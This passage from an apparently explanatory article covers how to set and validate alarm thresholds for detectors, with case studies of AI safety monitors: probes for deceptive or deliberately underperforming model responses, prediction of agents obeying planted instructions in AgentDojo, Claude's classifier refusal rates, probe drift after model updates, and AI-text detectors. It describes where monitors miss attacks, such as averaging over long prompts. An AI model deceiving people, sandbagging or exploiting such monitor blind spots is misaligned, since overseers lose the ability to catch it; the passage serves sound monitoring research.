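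Their solution is to leave a margin. In its simplest form, the operator collects m benign scores that played no part in training the detector, sets the threshold at the highest, and flags only items that score above it. Let x be the score that a share α of all benign items exceed. The true FPR is above α only if the threshold is below x, which requires all m benign scores to be below x. For independent scores, the chance of this is (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep that chance at or below δ, we need

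(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ, or m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

The inequality turns round because log(1 − α) is negative. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05:

| Limit on the FPR | Benign examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The equation is the same as for the rule of three. The result doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution or on how the detector works. Fewer examples give lower confidence in the same limit. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) used 150 normal items, which is enough for a limit of 2% but gives only 78% confidence in a limit of 1%.

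These are minimums, and setting the threshold at the highest benign score lowers recall. With 59 examples, the true FPR of such a threshold averages 1.7%, well below the 5% limit. More data allow a lower threshold with the same guarantee. For a 5% limit, Gao could use the second-highest of 100 benign scores in one test and the twelfth-highest of 372 in another. The first threshold flags 1% of the benign examples and the second flags 3%, so the margin below the limit shrinks as the sample grows.

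An operator can set the threshold at the lowest score among m positives and flag everything that scores at least that high. Recall is then below 95% only if all m positives come from the top 95% of positive scores, which has probability 0.95ᵐ. So 59 positives are enough for 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%, and 299 are enough for the same confidence that it is at least 99%.

Tong and colleagues also use their method to limit misses, since their main medical example is a cancer test, where a miss is the worse error. They also applied it to forecasting state-led mass killings, with only 60 positives among 6,365 observations. Half of the positives went to training, which left 30 for setting the threshold. For the best of their three models, they suggest limiting missed killings to 20%, with 90% confidence, if researchers can accept an FPR of up to 40%.

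This guarantee doesn't limit the FPR. If one of the 59 positives has an unusually low score, a threshold there may flag nearly everything.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a weaker guarantee that takes fewer examples. To limit the miss rate to α, the operator scores n positives and picks the highest threshold for which

(number missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

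The added 1 counts the next positive as a miss in advance. With 100 positives and a limit of 5%, the threshold can miss at most four. The minimum is 19 positives, with no misses allowed. If the next positive comes from the same source as the first 19, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance, or 5%, of scoring below all the others.

The limit holds on average over all the samples of positives the operator might have drawn, but not necessarily for the one actually drawn. If the threshold is the lowest of 19 scores, the chance that true recall is below 95% is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. With 59 scores, the chance is below 5%. An operator who sets one threshold and uses it for a year would probably prefer the stronger guarantee that 59 scores provide.

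Conformal risk control can also limit losses that are matters of degree. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it to a program that marks polyps in images of the gut, where the loss is the share of a polyp's pixels that the program misses. They used 1,000 images to choose the threshold and set a limit of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss was 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

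The basic method requires a loss that never increases as the threshold moves in a chosen direction. The miss rate never increases as the threshold falls, and the FPR never increases as it rises. Precision can go up or down as the threshold moves in either direction, so the basic method can't guarantee it. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* describes a monitor that applies the method to the FPR to decide when to stop a language model mid-answer. The monitor adds a small amount to the measured FPR before comparing it with the operator's limit.

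Both guarantees assume that future items come from the same source as the examples that set the threshold. Conformal risk control only needs the items to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Gao stresses that the stronger guarantee needs independent draws from one distribution. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that real data may not be exchangeable, and proposes a version for such cases. Attackers who change their methods after the operator sets the threshold break both assumptions, so a guarantee about recall is weakest against these attackers, where it would be most valuable. Guarantees about the FPR are safer because ordinary users have no reason to set off false alarms. However, what they ask about still changes over time.

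### Wrong labels

So far, every label has been correct. Suppose a detector is perfect and scores every harmful item above every benign one, but 6% of the items labelled positive are really benign. Flagging all the harmful items gives a measured recall of only 94%. To reach 95%, the threshold has to drop until the detector also flags a sixth of the mislabelled items. If these score like other benign items, it will flag a sixth of all benign items too, for an FPR95 of 17%. In general, if a share e of the labelled positives are benign and e is more than 5%, a perfect detector has

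FPR95 = (e − 5%) / e.

| Labelled positives that are benign | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| 4% | 0.98 | 96% | 0% |
| 6% | 0.97 | 94% | 17% |
| 10% | 0.95 | 90% | 50% |

AUROC and recall at a 1% FPR fall gradually as labelling errors increase. FPR95 doesn't change until the errors reach 5%, and then it rises steeply. The real effect may be smaller, because benign items that get mislabelled probably look more suspicious than most others.

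Error rates of this size are plausible. If a researcher instructs a model to deceive and labels every transcript as deceptive, each transcript in which the model ignored the instruction is mislabeled. In the earlier estimate from legal search, 35% of one expert's positives would be wrong by a second expert's standard. A detector that agreed perfectly with the second expert would have an FPR95 of 86% on the first expert's labels.

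The opposite error, harmful items mislabeled as benign, hardly affects FPR95. If 0.5% of the items labeled benign are harmful, a perfect detector at 95% recall flags 95% of those and no others in the benign set, so its measured FPR95 is just under 0.5%. But the same error can make recall measured at a very low FPR much too low. To keep the measured FPR at 0.1%, the threshold would have to be so high that the detector flagged only a fifth of the mislabeled items, and its measured recall would be 20%.

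Harmful conversations mislabeled as benign also matter when the threshold is set at the highest of 2,995 supposedly benign scores. If these scores come from random traffic in which one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, there is a 26% chance that at least one of them belongs to a harmful conversation. A perfect detector's threshold would then be set at a harmful conversation's score. If the sample contained just one harmful conversation, the detector would miss about half of all harmful conversations on average, though the limit on its false positive rate would still hold.

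Reading the highest-scoring benign items by hand finds most of these errors quickly, because there are so few such items. But correcting only the labels that count against a detector makes it look better than it is, so a fair check would also include a random sample of the items where the detector and the labels agree.

### Near-duplicates

All of these calculations count independent examples. Suppose a researcher writes 100 harmful prompts and has a language model reword each one ten ways, for 1,000 in total. If the detector catches 950 of them, the interval for recall appears to run from 93.5% to 96.3%. But if it always treats all ten versions of a prompt alike, there are really only 100 examples, and the interval is the one for 95 of 100, from 89% to 98%. Between these extremes, n items in groups of k are worth about

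n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent items, where r is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 prompts are worth about 180.

The threshold guarantee also needs independent examples. In one of Gao's tests, on AI agents that use a web browser, the data for setting the threshold contained only 23 independent kinds of task with safe behaviour. A limit of 10% requires 29, so no threshold qualified. Recording more steps from the same tasks would not have helped.

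The FPR also depends on what is counted, as it did with Axelsson's log records and events. Gao calculates that if each step of a safe task independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a ten-step task has a 40% chance of at least one.

Researchers can get valid confidence intervals from grouped data by resampling whole groups in the bootstrap. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) does this when measuring an attack that tries to identify a model's training images. It keeps all the image slices from one case together in each of 1,000 resamples and reports recall at a 1% FPR with the resulting interval.

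Duplicates that appear in both the training and test data cause a different problem, since the detector may have memorised them. Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests in one published test set also appeared in its training set. Removing them made little difference to the best detector's recall, which fell from 72% to 71% at a threshold meant to limit the FPR to 5%.

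## What detectors delivered once a threshold was set

Several recent studies of AI detectors report AUROC along with the recall and FPR at a threshold the researchers chose before the test, which lets readers check how good a guide AUROC was. The earlier calculation with bell curves of equal width gives the recall to expect from a detector with a given AUROC at any FPR. If the measured recall is far lower, the AUROC made the detector look better than it was.

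### Deception probes and two sets of negatives

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) tested whether a linear probe could recognise deceptive responses from Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model. In these responses, the model lied while playing a role, concealed insider trading, or deliberately did badly on a test. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold with an FPR of 1%, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

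The negatives for AUROC were honest responses in the same kinds of setting as the deceptive ones, while the negatives for the 1% threshold were ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception. An honest report from a model playing a stock trader probably looks much more like a deceptive report than a recipe does, so the probe may flag far more than 1% of honest reports.

If the scores of positives and negatives follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.96 has a recall of only 56% at a 1% FPR. To catch 95% of the positives, it would have to flag about 20% of the negatives.

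Setting the threshold on chat still makes sense, since most of what a monitor processes in use is ordinary conversation. There were also too few honest responses to set a 1% threshold on them. The insider-trading data contained 80 and the role-playing data 84, and 1% of either is less than one response.

AUROC was a fair guide to the miss rate when it was computed with the same negatives used to set the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) report that the AUROC against the chat responses was above 0.998 and the 1% threshold missed 4% of the deceptive responses in one dataset. Two bell curves of equal width with an AUROC of 0.998 would also give a 4% miss rate at that threshold.

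Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues nevertheless judged the performance insufficient for a robust defence against deception. Even with at least 95% recall, an FPR of 1% means 10,000 false alarms in a million ordinary responses. The recall figures also come from a few settings that researchers designed to produce deception. Recall might be lower for a model that deceived people in some other way, and one undetected deception could matter a great deal.

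### High AUROC, moderate recall

Gao ran four tests with thresholds that were meant to keep the FPR below 5% or 10%. Each test compared a detector that read only text, a probe that read a model's activations, and a combination of the two. The first was to recognise high-stakes requests. The second was to predict, before a language model wrote anything, whether it would refuse a request.

The third test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent's tools return text containing planted instructions. The detector had to predict whether the agent would carry out those instructions. In the fourth test, it had to predict whether an agent using a web browser would fail its task.

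The table shows the combined detector's results. The last column is the recall the detector would have at the measured FPR if its AUROC were the same and its scores for positives and negatives followed bell curves of equal width.

| Test | AUROC | FPR limit | Measured FPR | Recall | Recall expected from AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 5% | 0.7% | 64% | 48% |
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 10% | 2.3% | 74% | 67% |
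| Refusals | 0.935 | 5% | 2.4% | 72% | 57% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 10% | 9.1% | 78% | 79% |
| Planted instructions | 0.799 | 5% | 0% | 3% | – |
| Planted instructions | 0.799 | 10% | 20% | 58% | 63% |
| Browser tasks | 0.871 | 5% or 10% | no threshold | – | – |

Gao had required a recall of at least 80% at both limits, and no detector achieved it. But in the first two tests, each detector's recall was about as high as would be expected from its AUROC, or higher. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.957 can easily miss a third of the positives at a low FPR.

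Part of the shortfall came from the cautious thresholds. For high-stakes requests, Gao had only 69 negatives for setting the threshold, and had to use the highest score among them to be 95% sure that the FPR was below 5%. The measured FPR was only 0.7%. At an FPR of exactly 5%, recall would be 78% if the scores of positives and negatives followed bell curves of equal width. The browser test had too few negatives to set any threshold, which can't be seen from its AUROC of 0.871.

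Detectors with similar AUROCs can also differ widely in recall. On high-stakes requests, the text-only detector had an AUROC of 0.940, which was 0.017 below the combined detector's. At the threshold for the 5% limit, it caught 38% of the positives, while the combined detector caught 64%. The text-only detector's measured FPR was also lower, at 0.3% against 0.7%, so the comparison somewhat overstates the combined detector's advantage.

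Gao retrained the refusal probe to do well specifically at FPRs up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold for the 10% limit its recall rose from 78% to 81% and its FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Anyone choosing between the two versions by AUROC would have kept the version that did worse at the 10% limit. The result is tentative because Gao had already looked at the test data, and a similar attempt for the 5% limit reduced recall from 72% to 57%.

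### None of 38 cases

Another probe in the AgentDojo test averaged the activations over the whole request. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at the threshold for the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instructions, and at the 10% limit it caught four.

This is largely because the two numbers measure different things. The agent attempted each task up to ten times, with some randomness in its choices. AUROC compared single attempts, while the false alarm limit applied to whole cases. A case counted as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts raised a flag, and as a catch if any of its unsafe attempts did. The threshold therefore had to be above almost every case's highest-scoring safe attempt, which is much harder than being above most single attempts.

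Gao also calculated AUROC from the highest-scoring attempts in each case for the probe that read only the last token. The result, 0.803, was a much better warning of the probe's poor performance at the 5% limit, where it caught two of the 38 cases. The AUROC for single attempts correctly described how the probe ranked attempts, but it was a poor guide to alarms for whole cases.

The thresholds for the 10% limit failed differently. The last-token probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the text-only detector and the combination each did so in 15 (20%). If the test cases had come from the same source as the cases used to set the threshold, the probe would have had a less than 0.2% chance of raising 14 or more false alarms. The tasks had changed in some way, although the agent and the probe were the same.

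At the 5% limit, all the correct alarms and both of the text-only detector's false alarms came from tasks involving the messaging program Slack. That detector's FPR was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on the Slack tasks, so a company whose agents mostly use Slack could get an FPR far above 2.7%.

### How false alarms accumulate over a task

An agent may take dozens of actions on one task, and a monitor may check each of them. If each of n independent checks on a harmless task has a probability p of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

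1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| FPR per check | 1 check | 5 checks | 10 checks | 20 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 10% |

Real checks on one task are rarely independent. If a harmless task looks suspicious at one step, it probably looks suspicious at the next as well, so the false alarms are concentrated in fewer tasks. Without assuming independence, if each of n checks has a false positive rate of p, the rate for the whole task can be anywhere from p to n × p, or 5% to 50% for ten checks at 5%. Finding the actual rate requires counting how many harmless tasks raise at least one alarm.

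To keep the FPR at 5% for a task with ten independent checks, each check needs an FPR of about 0.5%. For a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 whose scores follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the FPR per check from 5% to 0.5% lowers recall per check from 75% to 40%. The monitor can make up for this loss if the agent misbehaves at many steps, because it has many chances to catch the agent, but not if the agent misbehaves at only one step.

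Gao's results show a similar trade-off. With one attempt per case and a 5% limit on the false positive rate (FPR), the text-only detector caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases. With ten attempts per case and a new threshold to match, it caught 2 of 38. The two sets of cases differ, so the extra attempts may not explain the whole drop. At the 10% limit, recall fell only from 64% to 58%, but the measured FPR rose from 9% to 20%.

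The same thing can happen within one long text, because a probe scores every token and has to combine the scores. Kramár and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on short prompts and on prompts of more than 900,000 tokens, which they made by adding code to shorter requests. A probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens flagged 1.1% of short harmless prompts but 82% of the very long ones, presumably because a few tokens out of 900,000 will score high by chance.

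Averaging over all the tokens avoids these false alarms but misses attacks in long prompts, because a short harmful request barely affects the average. A probe that did this flagged only 0.5% of long harmless prompts but missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages over stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. At the threshold where it flagged 0.7% of short harmless prompts, it flagged 1.2% of long ones and missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts.

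Anthropic's system checks Claude's answers as the model writes them, and one flag blocks the rest of the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that a single odd token could not block a harmless answer.

### Refusal rates on real traffic

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a "shadow deployment", in which a system makes decisions but doesn't act on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%, the rate given above. An earlier version, from 2025, had refused 0.38%.

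The 0.05% is a share of all queries, including any harmful ones, so the FPR can't be much above 0.05% and may be lower. If one query in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught every one, a fifth of its refusals would be correct.

Even at this low rate, someone who sent 1,000 harmless queries a year would have about a 39% chance of at least one refusal if refusals were random. In practice, refusals probably affect mostly people who ask about subjects close to the forbidden ones. The system screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

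The paper also shows how well a threshold set on one source of data works on another. For three earlier systems, the researchers set thresholds intended to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On real traffic, these systems refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of queries.

The errors were in the direction users would prefer, but a lower refusal rate may also mean lower recall. Some of the difference for the third system was to be expected, because the 0.1% applied to its second classifier alone, and in use that classifier received only what the first had flagged.

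### When the model changes but the threshold doesn't

When a company updates a model, the model's activations change, and the scores of a probe that reads them may change too. Shire and Kim measured what happens if the probe and its threshold stay the same.

They trained each probe to recognise harmful prompts, using 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts, then ran the same probe on a later version of the model. The main results cover 18 comparisons between public versions of open models, none larger than 9 billion parameters.

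The FPR at least doubled in ten comparisons, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other seven. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. The table shows five of the comparisons. A base model is trained only to continue text, and an instruct model is trained further to follow instructions.

| Update | New FPR relative to old | Recall before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
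| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17 times | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 times | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 times | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, both instruct | 1.03 times | 74%, 70% | 0.979, 0.975 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to v0.2, both instruct | 0.06 times | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the average FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table gives the average of the ratios over many random splits of the data, which differs slightly from the ratio of these averages.) After this update, the probe flagged safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process, 13.5 times as often as before.

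The last row is more worrying for safety. The probe caught half as many harmful prompts as before, but its AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. False alarms became rarer, so user complaints would not have revealed the problem either.

### Why a shift in scores does this

Suppose an update adds the same amount to every score. The items stay in the same order, so the ROC curve and AUROC don't change. But more scores are now above the old threshold, so the operating point moves along the curve towards the top right. If the update subtracts the same amount instead, the point moves towards the bottom left.

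Even a modest shift in scores can make a fixed threshold flag many more prompts. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean flags 1% of them. If all the scores rise by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new mean and flags 15%. For a detector with an AUROC of 0.917, whose harmless and harmful scores follow bell curves of equal width, the same shift would raise recall from 36% to 82%. Recall rose by a similar amount with the Mistral update in the first row, from 40% to 79%.

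Real updates can also change how spread out the scores are. Shire and Kim took the harmless prompts' scores under the old model, adjusted them to match the mean and standard deviation under the new one, and used the result to estimate the change in FPR. The estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in 90% of 63 comparisons, compared with 73% when they adjusted only the mean. In the 22 comparisons where the FPR had moved a lot, the method was less accurate, succeeding in 17, but it still did much better than adjusting only the mean, which succeeded in nine.

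AUROC was a fair guide to whether the probe was still worth using, since harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones after the model was updated, but it was useless for checking whether the threshold still worked. Shire and Kim tested a rule that raised a warning if AUROC fell by at least 0.05 or dropped below 0.70. Across 156 combinations of model update, dataset and layer, the rule caught only 2% of the cases in which the FPR had doubled or halved.

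### Resetting the threshold

The company can fix this by running the harmless prompts it used to set the old threshold through the updated model and picking a new threshold that flags 1% of them. This needs no new labels and no change to the probe. If the update shifted every score by the same amount, the new threshold shifts by that amount too, and FPR and recall return to their old values.

Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts in the nine comparisons where the FPR had generally risen most. The average FPR returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Recall did not always return to its old level, because the updates didn't move all scores equally. For the Mistral update in the first row, recall was 40% before the update and 35% at the new threshold.

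A company might instead reset the threshold on live traffic so that the detector flags the same share of prompts as before. This works if harmful prompts are as common as they were. In a simulation where their share rose from 1% to 5%, they took up most of the permitted flags. Recall fell to between 21% and 32%, and the FPR fell to between 12% and 31% of its target.

The stored prompts can also show whether the threshold needs to be reset. Counting how many of them the old threshold flags under the new model identified 94% of the cases where the FPR had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89% of the rest. An estimate based only on the mean and standard deviation of the prompts' scores did about equally well, at 92% and 90%.

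How often companies would need this is less clear. Eight of the ten large increases came from the first group of updates, which mostly turned base models into instruct models. A company with a chatbot would more often replace one instruct model with another. The second group was closer to that case, and three of its nine updates at least doubled or halved the FPR. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference. But even a one-in-three chance of such a change justifies checking after every update, especially as the check needs only 1,000 prompts.

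### False accusations by AI-text detectors

When a detector wrongly flags a person's essay as AI-written, the person may have no way to prove they wrote it. At an FPR of 0.5%, a university that checked 50,000 human-written essays a year would wrongly flag 250. Jabarian and Imas therefore recommend choosing a "policy cap", the highest FPR an institution will accept, and comparing detectors by how much AI text they miss while staying within that cap.

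Their test used 1,992 human passages from six kinds of writing, including novels, news articles and restaurant reviews, and the same number from each of four language models. The table shows the miss rates on text by Claude Opus 4, on which OriginalityAI and GPTZero did worst.

| Cap on the FPR | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.76% | 51.29% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.35% | 23.04% | 100% |
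| 1% | 0.15% | 13.68% | 2.91% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.77% | 2.91% |

GPTZero's AUROC was between 0.96 and 1.00 for every combination of language model and kind of writing, but it caught no AI text when its false positive rate was capped at 0.5%. The 0.71% of human passages that it flagged in the earlier comparison of thresholds had top scores, like the AI passages. No threshold could separate the two, so GPTZero could get below 0.71% only by flagging nothing. With a cap of 1%, it caught 97% of the same AI text.

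OriginalityAI had a different problem, in that its best threshold varied widely with the kind of writing. On novels by Claude Opus 4, its AUROC was 0.9999 because the AI passages almost always scored higher than the human ones, but many of them still had low scores. The best threshold was 0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés. With a separate threshold for novels, OriginalityAI missed only 0.2% of the AI passages at an FPR of 0.25%. A single threshold for all six kinds of writing had to be much too high for novels, which made up half of the test.

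AUROC was a good guide for Pangram, which was at or near the top on both measures, but a poor one for OriginalityAI and GPTZero. OriginalityAI had a higher AUROC than GPTZero on almost every kind of text, but it missed more of Claude Opus 4's text than GPTZero did when the false positive rate was capped at 1%, and less when it was capped at 0.5%.

These results are somewhat favourable to all the detectors, because Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds on the same passages they used for the test. The test also had too few passages to check the strictest cap, a false positive rate of 0.01%. One false alarm in 1,992 passages is already 0.05%, and Pangram and OriginalityAI each had one at that cap. Confirming a rate as low as 0.01% would take about 30,000 human passages with no false alarms.

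Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial products. It collected 495 human passages, each about 500 words long and published before 2022, from 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. It used each product's default verdict, which is what most teachers would see, rather than adjusting thresholds. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages. OriginalityAI flagged 19, or 3.8%, and 16 of those were fiction.

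If a detector raised no false alarms on 495 independent passages, we could be 95% confident that its true FPR was below about 0.6%. At 0.6%, the university with 50,000 essays would still wrongly flag 300. The real limit is higher, because Epoch AI took five passages from each author. If a detector always treated one author's passages alike, there would be only 99 independent examples and the limit would be 3%.

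OriginalityAI's 3.8% is about 35 times the 0.11% that Jabarian and Imas measured at a threshold of 0.5. The company may have changed the product or its default threshold between the two tests. The human texts also differed, since Jabarian and Imas took their fiction from novels published before 2000, while Epoch AI used short stories by authors with work available online. Both figures may be right, but a school can't assume that either applies to its own students' essays.

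All three products caught nearly all the text that language models wrote from a simple prompt. They missed considerably more when the models imitated a particular author's style, especially in scientific writing. Jabarian and Imas also found that OriginalityAI and GPTZero missed more AI text after another program had rewritten it to sound human.
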